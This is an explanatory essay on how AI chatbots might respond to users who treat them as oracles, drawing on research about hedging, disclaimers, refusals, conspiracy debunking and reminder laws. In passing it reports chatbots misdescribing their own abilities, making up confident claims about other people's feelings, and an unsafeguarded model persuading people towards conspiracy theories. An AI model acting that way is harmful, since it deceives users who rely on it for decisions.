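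A model playing a card reader can often step out of the role in one sentence. If the user asks about a job, it can say, "Leaving the cards aside for a moment, they can't tell you anything about this employer," and the user can still go back to the game afterwards. The model should also consider how a reading might affect other people. A dramatic card about betrayal is harmless at a party, but might not be if the user has just said that they suspect their wife.

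A tarot reading can be harmless even when the user isn't joking. The exam student, for example, found readings calming without believing them. A model that didn't know her view might mention the limits of tarot, but once she had explained it, a disclaimer with every card would only repeat what she had said.

### Religious practice

A religious user who asks for a prayer or the meaning of a verse may be completely serious without crediting the AI with special insight. The model can answer from within the tradition, with phrases such as "in Catholic teaching" or "many Sunni scholars read this verse as". If it quotes scripture, it should give the chapter and verse so the user can check that the passage exists.

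Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, the model should present less mainstream religious and cultural traditions respectfully and with proper context. One example is the jirga, a council of elders that settles disputes in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan. The approved answer explains why communities value it and mentions criticism of some of its rulings. OpenAI rejects an answer saying that modern courts should probably replace it. An answer about the I Ching could similarly explain what a figure of six lines means to people who use the book.

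The situation changes when a user writes, "God is speaking to me through you, and he wants me to leave my husband." The model has good grounds to comment on where its text came from, but can't settle whether God exists or can act through ordinary things. A possible reply is:

> I wrote that message from what I learned in training and what you told me, and nothing suggests it came from anywhere else. I'd ask you not to treat it as an instruction from God, least of all about your marriage. I'm happy to talk about what has been happening at home. Is there someone you trust in your congregation who could talk it over with you too?

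Some believers would object that God can speak through anything, including a machine's text. The reply doesn't try to refute that. It does withdraw the claim that the chatbot delivered a command, and it gives the user somewhere else to take the question. Religious leaders also warn against using AI as an oracle, so this correction need not come across as an attack on the user's faith. (A user who may be delusional or in danger needs more than this, and clinicians give separate advice on how to respond.)

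### How quickly should a model correct the belief?

People who agree on all the replies above can still disagree about how readily a model should correct a user who hasn't asked. The main argument for prompt correction is that silence misleads the user. If the woman writes "since you can see what he's thinking" and the chatbot goes straight to advice, she may reasonably conclude that it accepts her description. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, leaving out the correction could count as lying by omission.

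It also helps to correct the user early, because false beliefs in the Claude conversations often grew step by step, and a correction in the second message has much less to undo than one in the fiftieth. Unlike a friend, who can bring up a misunderstanding the next day, a chatbot may not get another chance, because the user might close the conversation and act on what it told them.

The argument against correcting users right away is that many ask personal questions only for convenience, so a model that corrected them all would often lecture people for no reason. A user who has chosen a religious or cultural practice may also take an unrequested remark about evidence as contempt for it.

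Models also correct beliefs that a user has only reported. In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (August 2026), Nguyen and Salim gave ten models prompts such as "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The models could answer yes, no or undeterminable. The right answer was always yes, whether or not X was true, because the question was only about what the user believed. The prompts covered 500 true and 500 false claims and 18 ways of expressing a belief, including "I suppose", "I was told" and "I seriously doubt".

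The models often assessed whether a claim was true when they should have reported what the person believed. With "I believe", they answered correctly 28 percentage points more often when the claim was true than when it was false. The gap was 50 points for "I vaguely remember" and 49 for "I am certain". It reversed for "I seriously doubt", with models answering correctly 14 points more often when the claim was false. They were apparently more likely to accept that someone doubted a falsehood than that someone doubted a fact.

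Nguyen and Salim also used another model to sort a sample of the written reasoning. In about 43 percent of the sample, the model had mainly checked whether the claim was true. When the claim was false, these answers were right 25.1 percent of the time, compared with 75.8 percent for the rest. That comparison alone can't show that fact-checking caused the errors, because the same wording might lead to both. So they added an instruction that required, allowed or prohibited fact-checking. The table shows how often the models answered correctly when the claim was false.

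| How the user expressed the belief | No added instruction | Fact-checking required | Fact-checking allowed | Fact-checking prohibited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I believe", "think", "suppose" or "am certain" (average) | 48.3% | 37.2% | 56.8% | 80.7% |
| "I vaguely remember" | 33.4% | 25.0% | 39.3% | 62.0% |
| "I am 80% confident" | 57.0% | 36.0% | 59.1% | 81.5% |
| "I seriously doubt" | 69.1% | 61.2% | 72.0% | 80.6% |

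The models could therefore often report the belief but were doing the wrong task. Since "yes" was always the correct answer, part of the gain could also have come from models agreeing more readily.

Among the five largest models, accuracy on false claims stayed at 73 percent or more when the user's stated confidence was between 0 and 80 percent. At 100 percent confidence, it fell by 18 to 48 points, depending on the model. A user who writes "I am 100 percent confident that the chatbot foresaw my accident" may therefore be especially likely to get a fact-check when they only wanted the model to record what they believe.

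The test was artificial, since people rarely ask a chatbot whether they themselves believe what they have just said, and the conversations were one message long. The models were all open-weight (anyone can download them), and the leading closed models may behave differently. The claims also had clear-cut answers, unlike many beliefs about a chatbot's insight. The study shows that models can confuse these two tasks, but not how often users encounter the problem.

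A user who describes a belief that an AI has secret insight may not share it. Someone might write, "My mother thinks ChatGPT is an angel. Help me explain to my brother what she believes." A useful reply would describe the mother's view accurately and perhaps ask how it is affecting her. Arguing that ChatGPT isn't an angel would be correcting the wrong person. The same applies to a novelist writing a character who worships a machine, or a researcher summarizing interviews.

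A model can acknowledge a belief without endorsing it. "You believe the chatbot foresaw your accident" is accurate even if the chatbot foresaw nothing. If the user only wanted a diary entry, the model can stop there. If they then ask whether to follow the chatbot's next warning, the model should add that it has no evidence that the chatbot foresaw anything. Nguyen and Salim warn that an instruction against fact-checking could also suppress legitimate corrections, so a company that used it everywhere to make its chatbot less argumentative would risk losing those corrections.

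A chatbot has the most reason to correct a user promptly when the user is about to act on the belief, when another person could suffer for it, or when the chatbot itself made the false claim. If it told the woman yesterday that her former partner still loves her, it should withdraw the claim and explain that it was guessing and had no basis for stating this as fact. It should also answer honestly whenever someone sincerely asks what it can know, even during a role play.

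A model has more reason not to correct a user who is playing, is practising a religion without claiming that the AI has special access, is describing someone else's belief, or has already shown that they understand the AI's limits. If a user writes "I know you can't really tell, but what's your guess?", the model can give a guess, labelled as one, without explaining those limits again. If the user later writes "you told me he loves me", they have stopped treating it as a guess, and the model should correct them.

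Many messages don't show which of these situations applies. A model can often acknowledge the limits of what it knows within the answer, with words such as "from what you've described", instead of adding a disclaimer. When much depends on the answer, it can ask, "Is this for fun, or are you going to decide something based on it?"

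## Do statements of limits change how far people trust an AI?

A user can read "I can't tell what he feels" and still treat the rest of the reply as fact. Researchers test whether statements of limits work by asking users how much they trust an AI, counting how often users follow its answers, or checking how often users end up right. One of these measures can rise while another falls.

Suppose a student asks a chatbot ten yes-or-no questions, and it gets six right. If he follows every answer, he scores six. Now suppose every answer carries a warning that AI makes mistakes. He trusts the chatbot less and gives the opposite answer on five questions, but the warning doesn't help him choose which five. On average he would reverse three right answers and two wrong ones and score five, slightly worse than if he had followed every answer. If the chatbot had expressed doubt only about its four wrong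 answers, he could have reversed those and scored ten.

Most experiments use questions with known answers, because researchers can't score answers about things like a former partner's feelings. The experiments therefore measure how much people rely on an AI for ordinary facts, which is only indirect evidence about whether they believe it has hidden knowledge.

### "I'm not sure, but..."

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment in which 404 American crowd workers answered eight yes-or-no medical questions that few people could answer from memory. One group worked without AI. The others saw answers attributed to a fictional AI search engine, which the researchers had actually collected from Microsoft's Copilot in July 2023. Half of these answers were wrong. All participants could search the web.

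For some participants, half of the AI's answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". Others saw impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear, but it seems", and a third group saw none. The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge was not a sign that an answer was wrong.

| | No AI | AI without hedges | AI with impersonal hedges | AI with first-person hedges |
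|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 58.4% | 80.9% | 77.6% | 74.8% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1 to 5) | | 3.95 | 3.80 | 3.66 |
| Belief that the AI is trustworthy (1 to 5) | | 3.90 | 4.00 | 3.86 |
| Wish to use the AI (1 to 5) | | 3.25 | 3.36 | 2.91 |
| Answered correctly | 74.2% | 63.9% | 67.9% | 72.8% |
| Answered correctly when the AI was wrong | 64.7% | 33.0% | 40.1% | 47.8% |

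First-person hedges made people agree with the AI less often and answer correctly more often. Impersonal hedges had weaker effects that could be due to chance. Neither kind clearly changed how trustworthy people thought the system was, so a survey of perceived trustworthiness alone would have missed the change in behaviour.

Random hedges could improve accuracy because participants could also search the web. In the first-person group, participants reported searching the web themselves for 34 percent of hedged answers and 23 percent of unhedged ones. The group without AI searched for 93 percent of the questions and was the most accurate. Hedging therefore undid only part of the harm from an AI that was wrong half the time.

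Hedges placed at random would be less useful with a more accurate AI. In the impersonal group, a hedge raised users' accuracy by about 15 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 12 when the AI was right. If those effects held elsewhere, such hedges would do more harm than good once the AI was right more than about 57 percent of the time, or around 70 percent for first-person hedges. This is a rough calculation from an exploratory analysis, and across whole groups the hedges did not lower accuracy on the questions the AI got right. Still, current chatbots are right far more often than Copilot was here, so it matters more that they express doubt about the answers that are likely to be wrong.

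First-person hedges also seemed to make people warier of unhedged answers. When the AI was wrong and expressed no doubt, people in the first-person group still answered correctly 44 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent in each of the other two AI groups. Participants' comments may explain this, since those who read "I'm not sure" more often blamed the system's own limits, while those who read "it's not clear" more often blamed a hard question or conflicting information. By analogy, telling the woman "it's unclear what he feels" might suggest that her former partner is hard to read, while "I can't tell what he feels" makes it plainer that the chatbot has no access to his mind.

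The strength of the wording matters too. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), 4 percent of people relied on a trivia answer introduced with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", compared with 52 percent for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96 percent for "I am certain it's". The shares are all multiples of four, so each phrase probably had only about 25 judgments.

Milder words are harder to interpret. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reports that people use and understand "possible" to mean anything from a 17 to an 89 percent chance. They also take it to mean a higher chance when the outcome is worse, for example when a doctor mentions possible deafness rather than possible insomnia. If a chatbot tells the woman "it's possible that he still loves you", she could take that to mean almost any probability.

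### What people infer from an explanation

A chatbot can express doubt in the right places only if it has some estimate of how reliable each answer is. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared such estimates with what users believed. They calculated a model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to possible answers. Without seeing those numbers, participants read the model's explanation and estimated the chance that its answer was right.

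Across two experiments, 301 people each judged 40 answers to exam or trivia questions. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all of which newer models have since replaced. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models were right only 50 to 63 percent of the time.

People generally overestimated the models' accuracy and were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the model's own confidence was higher for the right one 75 to 78 percent of the time. People rated the right one as more likely to be correct only 59 to 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The *user calibration gap* is the difference between what the model's probabilities indicate and what users infer.

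In the second experiment, some explanations ran to about 100 words, while others were a single sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]." People trusted the longer explanations more but were no better at spotting wrong answers. A statement of limits could therefore lose much of its effect if three paragraphs about a former partner's psychology follow it.

The second experiment also varied whether the model wrote that it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and people adjusted their estimates accordingly. To test whether accurate statements of doubt would help, Steyvers and colleagues selected the cases where the wording happened to match the model's calculated confidence. In those cases the gap was much smaller, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation from existing data, and nobody used a chatbot that matched its wording to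 its confidence.

But the participants' own answers to the exam questions did not become more accurate. They could see that an answer was doubtful but didn't know enough to find a better one. When they gave a different answer from the model's, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right 39 percent of the time on the same questions. People in Kim and colleagues' experiment could search the web, which probably explains much of the difference between the two results.

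An honest "I can't tell" is less useful to someone who can't look for the answer elsewhere. It could make the woman rightly less certain of her former partner's feelings, which might be enough to stop her from waiting for him, but it wouldn't tell her what he feels.

### When the AI declines to answer

An AI should sometimes decline to answer, and users don't like it when it does. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 Americans 18 questions with answers from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some answers were true, and the researchers had the models write others that were false. The AI declined to answer none, two or four of the questions, depending on the group. When it declined, it either gave no reason or explained that it had found too little or conflicting information.

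People were most satisfied with true answers, then false ones, then refusals. They rated the false answers about 0.8 points less accurate than the true ones on a five-point scale, so they had not simply mistaken them for true. Many apparently preferred a doubtful answer to none. The woman might likewise prefer an invented account of her former partner's feelings to none, even if she half suspects the chatbot made it up.

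Giving a reason for refusing made users more satisfied when refusals were rare. Average satisfaction with a refusal rose from 1.23 to 1.91 out of 5 when the AI declined twice, but only from 1.24 to 1.41 when it declined four times, a difference that could be due to chance. Each refusal was a single sentence and offered no other help. Users might be more satisfied with a reply that declines to predict a job offer but helps the applicant write to the recruiter.

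Nahar and colleagues found no sign that an AI's answers gain credibility when it sometimes admits ignorance. People rated its other answers as equally accurate whether or not it had refused some questions. Refusals didn't lower the system's overall rating, except among people who strongly dislike uncertainty. Those people preferred the AI that always answered, and were somewhat worse at telling true answers from false ones. People who treat an AI as an oracle because they can't bear not knowing may resemble this group, but the study didn't test this. It also left out questions on religion and superstition, and it measured ratings, not whether anyone acted on an answer.

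### Warnings on every answer

Many chatbots display a general notice that their answers may be inaccurate. Such a notice can correct people's average level of trust. If a chatbot is right 80 percent of the time and users expect 95, a notice that lowers their estimate to 80 makes it accurate. But the notice doesn't help them tell which answers are wrong, because it accompanies all of them.

A statement of uncertainty about a particular answer can make people less likely to agree with it. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants who saw impersonal hedges on only some answers agreed with 71 percent of the hedged answers and 85 percent of the rest. A notice on every answer couldn't have produced that difference. But the experiment had no group that saw a general notice, so it doesn't show how much better specific statements are.

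Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, looked separately at disclaimers and expressions of uncertainty in 489,283 exchanges from public chat collections. They recorded whether the user's next message accepted the answer, checked it ("What is your source?") or challenged it ("That's wrong"). Users generally checked and challenged answers more when either feature was present. Expressions of uncertainty, but not disclaimers, were linked slightly more to checking than to challenging.

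This is weak evidence for specific statements. The researchers detected both features by matching word patterns, so a disclaimer could also be about the particular question. Difficult questions may lead a chatbot to hedge and a user to check, even if the hedge has no effect. The logs don't show whether anyone left the chat to look something up, and "checking" included asking the same chatbot for confirmation.

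A notice that tells users to verify an answer helps only if they do so, and its effect also depends on where they look. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment with warm and neutral chatbots, participants who consulted a second AI tended to be more accurate, while those who used ordinary web search did not. A second chatbot can help with a question about plant species, but if two chatbots tell a woman that her former partner still loves her, she may mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

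### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

An AI can change beliefs that people have held for years by giving them evidence. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those reasons over three rounds of conversation, which took about eight minutes. A control group chatted with the AI about something else, such as whether they preferred dogs or cats. The two main experiments included 2,190 believers.

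In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group on a scale from 0 to 100 (95 percent confidence interval 13.8 to 19.7). In the second, it fell by 12.3 points more. After the conversation in the first experiment, 27 percent of the believers had dropped below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2 percent of the control group. The researchers found no significant return of the belief after ten days or two months. However, most people still leaned towards their theory, and the main measure was stated belief, not behaviour.

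A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading. A few participants had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as the CIA's MK Ultra programme of mind-control experiments. Their belief didn't fall significantly, although the AI had instructions to argue against it. This group was too small to establish much, but the result suggests that the AI couldn't talk people out of every belief it argued against.

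The facts seem to have caused most of the drop in belief. *Just the facts*, a follow-up with 1,297 people, tested eight versions of the conversation. Belief still fell when people knew that the AI wanted to change their minds, and when it offered information without trying to persuade them. The effect disappeared only when the AI tried to persuade people without giving counterevidence.

Responding to the person's own reasons also seems to help. After the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, researchers tested a similar conversation on new conspiracy theories about the shooting. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* reports that the AI reduced belief by 0.38 standard deviations compared with control participants, who had either read a fact sheet or discussed another subject with the AI. Similarly, a company's help page on how chatbots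 work might help less than a reply that addresses what convinced the user.

Studies disagree about whether telling people that facts come from an AI changes how much the facts persuade them. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), 955 participants talked to GPT-4o. Some were told it was an AI and others that it was an expert, and belief fell by about the same amount under both labels. Many of those told it was an expert clearly thought it was human, but about a fifth suspected an AI.

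*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) found a large difference in conversations about COVID-19. Conspiracy beliefs fell by 7.9 points more than in a control group when people knew they were talking to an AI, and by 13.8 points more when they thought they were talking to a person. Participants also saw the supposed person as more neutral, the opposite of what the machine heuristic would predict. The researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, which may have left a more trusting group. People may also have become more suspicious of AI since the earlier study, or may care more about the source when the subject is their health.

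### When the AI corrects a belief about itself

None of these experiments tried to correct a belief about the AI doing the correcting, and there are reasons to expect that to be harder. Evidence about a political assassination exists outside the chatbot, in documents and witness statements. But when a chatbot tells a user that it has no access to other people's thoughts, it is describing itself, and chatbots sometimes describe their own abilities wrongly. A user who has learned that chatbots make things up could reasonably doubt this denial too.

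Boissin and colleagues tested both conspiracy theories and other beliefs that most experts reject, such as pseudoscientific claims. Belief in the conspiracy theories fell by 10 points, but belief in the other claims fell by only 5. The belief that a chatbot can see the future is more like pseudoscience than a conspiracy theory, so a conversation might change it less.

A chatbot can still address the user's own evidence, which seems to be the most important part of the method. Suppose a user believes a chatbot has hidden knowledge because it correctly answered three yes-or-no questions about his future. If it was only guessing, it had a one in eight chance of getting all three right, so among a thousand people who each asked three such questions, about 125 would see a perfect record. The user can check this arithmetic himself, so he doesn't have to trust the chatbot.

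Without evidence of this kind, a user who treats the chatbot as an oracle may accept that it isn't one simply because it told her so. Her belief is now more accurate, but she is still deferring to the chatbot and might change her mind if another chat told her the opposite. Costello and colleagues found larger effects among people who trusted generative AI more, so the users who most need the correction may accept it most readily, but for a poor reason.

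A general warning against AI wouldn't solve this, because it can make the AI's corrections less persuasive along with its errors. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which people who were strongly warned that a model was politically biased found it less persuasive when it challenged their views. Their general trust in AI chatbots fell slightly too.

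A source can have no hidden knowledge and still be right about its limits, so the paradox isn't a contradiction. People often have good reason to believe an admission that goes against the speaker's interest, such as a fortune-teller's confession that she invents her readings. The conspiracy experiments suggest that people don't simply defer to an AI, because on average it didn't change their minds when it offered no evidence. But participants could hardly have checked all its facts in eight minutes, so they were still trusting it to report them accurately. Their trust was more like the tenant's trust in a translation than belief in an oracle, and the fact-checker's results suggest it was mostly justified.

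The correction depends least on the chatbot's authority when users can repeat the test on their own. If the woman asks about her former partner in two new chats, giving the same details, the chatbot may say in one that he still loves her and in the other that he has moved on. She would then see for herself that the answers don't come from knowledge of him, and she could remember that the next time a chatbot claimed to know.

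## When does a correction make matters worse?

The test with two new chats would go wrong if both happened to give the woman the same answer. Researchers call it *backfire* when a correction strengthens the belief it should have weakened. Backfire is rare, though many people came to think it was the normal result of correcting someone. But a chatbot that talks about its own knowledge can cause problems that a newspaper's correction can't.

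### The search for the backfire effect

The idea became famous through a 2005 experiment with 130 students, reported in *When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010). The students read a mock news story about a speech in which President George W. Bush defended the Iraq war in words that could suggest Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction. For some students, the story added that an official report had found no stockpiles or active weapons programme. All the students then said whether they agreed that Iraq had such weapons and hid or destroyed them just before US troops arrived.

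Among conservatives, agreement rose from 32 percent without the correction to 64 percent with it. Among everyone else, it fell from 22 to 13 percent. Nyhan and Reifler suggest that people mentally argue against unwelcome information and may end up with more reasons for their belief than they started with. But the experiment included only 33 conservatives. When the researchers ran a simpler version in 2006, the correction made conservatives less likely to believe the weapons existed.

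Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then looked for the effect on a much larger scale. Poynter (2016) describes an early round in which 8,100 people read corrections of politicians' claims on 36 topics. Only one correction, again about the weapons in Iraq, backfired, and it stopped doing so when the researchers simplified the wording. They later expanded the work to 52 topics and more than 10,000 people, and Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018) reports no backfire on any topic. Corrections clearly improved conservatives' beliefs on 83 percent of the topics and liberals' on 85 percent.

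Nyhan (2021) came to the same view in *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, calling backfire "extremely rare in practice" and complaining that journalists had made far too much of the 2010 result.

Researchers also worried that repeating a myth to correct it would make it more familiar, and so more believable. According to *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, the only clear demonstration was an unpublished experiment with a flyer that set myths about the flu vaccine beside the facts. Half an hour later, readers remembered many of the myths as facts. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* repeated a later study of this kind with more reliable measures and found no backfire. It is therefore probably harmless for a chatbot to name the belief it is correcting, as in "you said I can see his messages, but I can't".

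For ordinary factual corrections, the risk of backfire is too small to justify keeping quiet, but it isn't zero. Finding no backfire on 52 topics is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6 percent, and an average can hide a few people whose beliefs moved the wrong way. None of the topics concerned whether a machine has secret powers.

A correction is more likely to wear off than to make matters worse. Nyhan gives the example of Barack Obama's birth certificate. After the White House released it in April 2011, more Americans accepted that Obama was born in the United States, but by 2012 the number had fallen back to its earlier level. Corrections also often don't reach the people who need them. Before the 2016 election, only 3 percent of Americans who read a debunked article on an untrustworthy website also read the fact-check. A chatbot has an advantage because it is already talking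 to the person who holds the belief, but that person can hear the opposite from a tarot app the next evening.

Even beliefs that an AI has just created seem fairly easy to reverse. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked people about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of, then had a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards argue that the theory was true. Belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers then told these people that the AI had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims one by one. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. This is some of the closest evidence on what happens when a chatbot withdraws its own claims, but the beliefs were only minutes old, and a user who has been building on a false claim for months may be much harder to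 persuade.

Clumsy corrections didn't backfire on average either. The November 2026 version of *Just the facts*, which adds a second experiment, reports that belief in a conspiracy theory fell by 10.9 points in the standard conversation and by 11.9 when the researchers presented it as a debate. When the AI tried to persuade people without evidence, belief still fell by 3.8 points. That drop is small, given that belief also fell by 1.4 points among people in the second experiment who discussed something unrelated.

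### When a denial sounds like a cover-up

Someone who thinks a company is hiding what its AI knows will expect the AI to deny it. On OpenAI's forum, a user in *ChatGPT Sentience, Identity, Emergence* describes creating stable "entities" inside ChatGPT and says OpenAI makes every effort to remove them. The user also calls the company's classifiers, which screen messages, a form of censorship. To someone who believes this, a more cautious reply from ChatGPT could look like proof that OpenAI has interfered.

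A model's written reasoning can raise the same suspicion. In *ChatGPT Thought 'Suspicious' but Wrote 'Unlikely'*, the blogger odakin describes a case where ChatGPT's reasoning mentioned growing suspicions about the records of an incident, but its final answer called the suspicion unlikely. The reasoning also included a label about checking compliance with OpenAI's policies, and odakin concluded that the model had censored itself. But by odakin's own account, the label came just before the line about suspicions, so the check didn't stop the model from writing it. A model may also consider an idea and then reject it for good reasons. The suspicion isn't absurd, though, because companies do give models hidden instructions and train them to avoid some subjects.

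*Bayes' rule*, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how a denial can make such a user more confident. Suppose he thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a chatbot has hidden knowledge. If it does, he thinks its makers have almost certainly trained it to say otherwise, so he gives a denial a 95 percent chance. If it doesn't, he gives a denial only an 80 percent chance, because some chatbots play along. After the denial, his belief should be:

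(0.30 × 0.95) ÷ (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.80) ≈ 0.34

A user might assume that 300 of every 1,000 chatbots have hidden knowledge, and that 285 of those 300 would deny it, as would 560 of the other 700. On those assumptions, 285 of the 845 denials, or 34 percent, come from chatbots with hidden knowledge, up from the 30 percent he started with. His assumptions are wrong, but he has calculated correctly from them, so the denial leaves him slightly more convinced.

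One denial can't do much damage here, because his belief would rise only to 35 percent even if he were certain that a chatbot with hidden knowledge would deny having it. But ten denials would raise it to about 70 percent if he treated each one as new evidence. He would be wrong to do so, because a chatbot that denies something once will usually deny it again for the same reason. Repeating a denial more firmly is therefore unlikely to help and might do some harm.

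If chatbots without hidden knowledge always denied having it, instead of 80 percent of the time, the same denial would lower his belief to 29 percent. In Moore and colleagues' logs, chatbots often misdescribed what they could do. Every chatbot that goes along with a user's belief in hidden knowledge makes an honest denial from another chatbot less convincing.

A test can change his mind much more than a denial can. If he believes the chatbot can read his thoughts, he can use a random number generator to pick a number from 1 to 100, keep it to himself and ask the chatbot what it is. A chatbot that is guessing has a 99 percent chance of being wrong. Suppose he agrees beforehand that a chatbot with hidden knowledge would fail only 20 percent of the time. If the chatbot then fails, his belief should drop from 30 percent to about 8 percent.

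| What happens | Chance of this with hidden knowledge | Chance of this without it | Belief afterwards (from 0.30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot denies having hidden knowledge | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.34 |
| It gets the number wrong | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| It gets the number wrong, but he had an excuse ready | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.28 |
| It gets the number right | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| It gets a yes-or-no question right | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

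These probabilities are invented, but they show when a test would be unwise. A yes-or-no question is a bad test because a chatbot with no hidden knowledge will get it right half the time, and the user will then believe in it more. Even in the number test, a lucky guess will convince one person in a hundred, so it is better to agree on several rounds and count them all.

An excuse can make the test useless. If the user already thinks that a spirit won't answer trivial questions, or that the company blocks correct answers, he expects a failure whether or not the chatbot has hidden knowledge. The chatbot can ask beforehand, "What would you conclude if I got it wrong?" If he says "nothing", the test is pointless.

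Some tests of a chatbot's claims are a bad idea no matter how likely the claims are. Nobody should stop taking a medicine to see whether a prediction comes true, or follow a neighbour to find out whether the chatbot was right about him. A frightened person may also treat any result as a sign.

When no test is suitable, an explanation will probably work better than another denial. The review *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?* explains that people are reluctant to give up a false account of events if the correction leaves a gap in the story. Saying "I don't have secret knowledge" leaves such a gap, which the AI can fill by telling the user that a detail came from a saved note.

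Admitting what is uncertain also makes sense. *Growing reports of conscious AI from chat interactions* introduces a guide for people who believe their chatbot is conscious, in which researchers write that today's AIs are probably not conscious, but that nobody can be certain. A reader who expects a cover-up has less to object to in that answer than in a flat no. But hidden knowledge is often easier to rule out than consciousness, and a model shouldn't pretend to be unsure whether it can see a stranger's phone.

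### When a disclaimer sounds honest

Admitting its limits might make an AI seem more trustworthy, and people might then trust it even on the point it warned them about. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) reports signs of this from a survey of 52 people. Each participant read about ten short paragraphs of advice on finance, medicine or AI. Some paragraphs had no disclaimer, and others had one in small type at the end, in bold at the end or in a banner at the top. Participants rated how much they trusted each paragraph and how much the disclaimer had influenced them.

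The disclaimer's placement made no statistically significant difference. Average reported influence ranged from 3.12 out of 5 with no disclaimer to 3.40 with a bold one. The 3.12 is odd, because people were reporting moderate influence from a disclaimer that wasn't there. They may have been thinking of the other paragraphs or just picking the middle of the scale, and either way the question didn't measure what it was supposed to.

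The "transparency paradox" in the paper comes from open comments. One participant, for example, said the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits and that this increased their confidence. This shows that a person can react this way, but not how often people do. The disclaimer on the AI paragraphs also described them as general information about AI systems, so the survey may have tested something different from a chatbot's statement about itself.

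There is little sign of the effect in larger experiments. Kim and colleagues found that first-person hedges hardly changed how trustworthy people thought an AI was, and Nahar and colleagues found that occasional refusals didn't make an AI's other answers more credible.

If a chatbot accurately says which questions it can't answer, users have reason to take its other answers somewhat more seriously. But it is a mistake to extend that trust to the claim the disclaimer was about. The woman would be making this mistake if she thought, "It was honest enough to say it can't read his mind, so when it says he misses me, it must have a good reason."

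### Reminders that a chatbot isn't human

New York requires companion chatbot companies to tell users at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't a person and can't feel human emotions. California passed a similar law in October 2025 that focuses more narrowly on minors. *Ask the expert* (Higley, 2026) describes both laws in an interview with the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo, who thinks such reminders may be useless or even dangerous. The *Supplementary Report* (2026), published by Virginia's legislative staff, counts around 100 chatbot bills in US states in 2026, of which 16 became law, though not all of them are about reminders.

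Campos-Castillo and the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius argued in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026 that reminding people that no human is listening could make them more dependent on a chatbot. The laws are based on the assumption that such reminders reduce dependence, but several studies have found that people with strong attachments to chatbots already know they aren't talking to a human. Many confide in a chatbot precisely because it isn't a person who might judge them or gossip, and confiding tends to strengthen the attachment.

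Reminding users that a chatbot isn't human might also hurt them. In UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, Laestadius says that an isolated person may feel even more alone after hearing that their one source of support isn't human. The researchers worry most that a vulnerable person could want to leave this reality to join the chatbot in its own. They point to a young person who expressed a similar wish in a final message before dying by suicide. Some users feel sad about confiding in an AI without any reminder. A participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) told a chatbot, "I feel really sad that I'm venting to an AI", because there seemed to be nobody else.

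That message doesn't show that a reminder contributed to the death. Laestadius also cites users of the companion app Replika who felt suicidal after their chatbot behaved erratically, but an unexpected change of personality is different from a notice that appears every three hours. The argument makes harm plausible but doesn't establish how common it would be. An expert panel of the American Psychological Association has recommended such notifications.

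No published trial seems to settle the question. Laestadius explains why in *Should chatbots remind you that they're not real?* (Kokal, 2026). The people it most concerns are in emotional crisis, which is hard to imitate in a laboratory, and an experiment on them would have trouble getting ethical approval. Chatbot companies have the relevant data, and she would like them to share it and commit to publishing the findings whatever they are. She objects to repeated reminders that the user hasn't asked for, but says a chatbot should never lie about being an AI.

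This debate is about telling users that a chatbot isn't human, which is different from telling them that it has no hidden knowledge. A user who treats a chatbot as an oracle usually knows that it is a machine, and may trust it for that reason. The man in the *Rolling Stone* story, for example, sometimes said that a chatbot was God, according to his partner. A notice that it wasn't human would probably not have surprised him. The New York reminder doesn't mention what the AI can know, so a user could accept it and still believe that the chatbot can see the future.

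The second message may also be less painful for a lonely person. "I can't tell what he feels" corrects a claim about the former partner without telling the woman that she has nobody to talk to. It can still upset her if she was relying on the answer. The AI should say it when she asks what he feels, and offer to keep talking about it, rather than say it on a timer that would interrupt unrelated conversations.

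### Users who may be delusional

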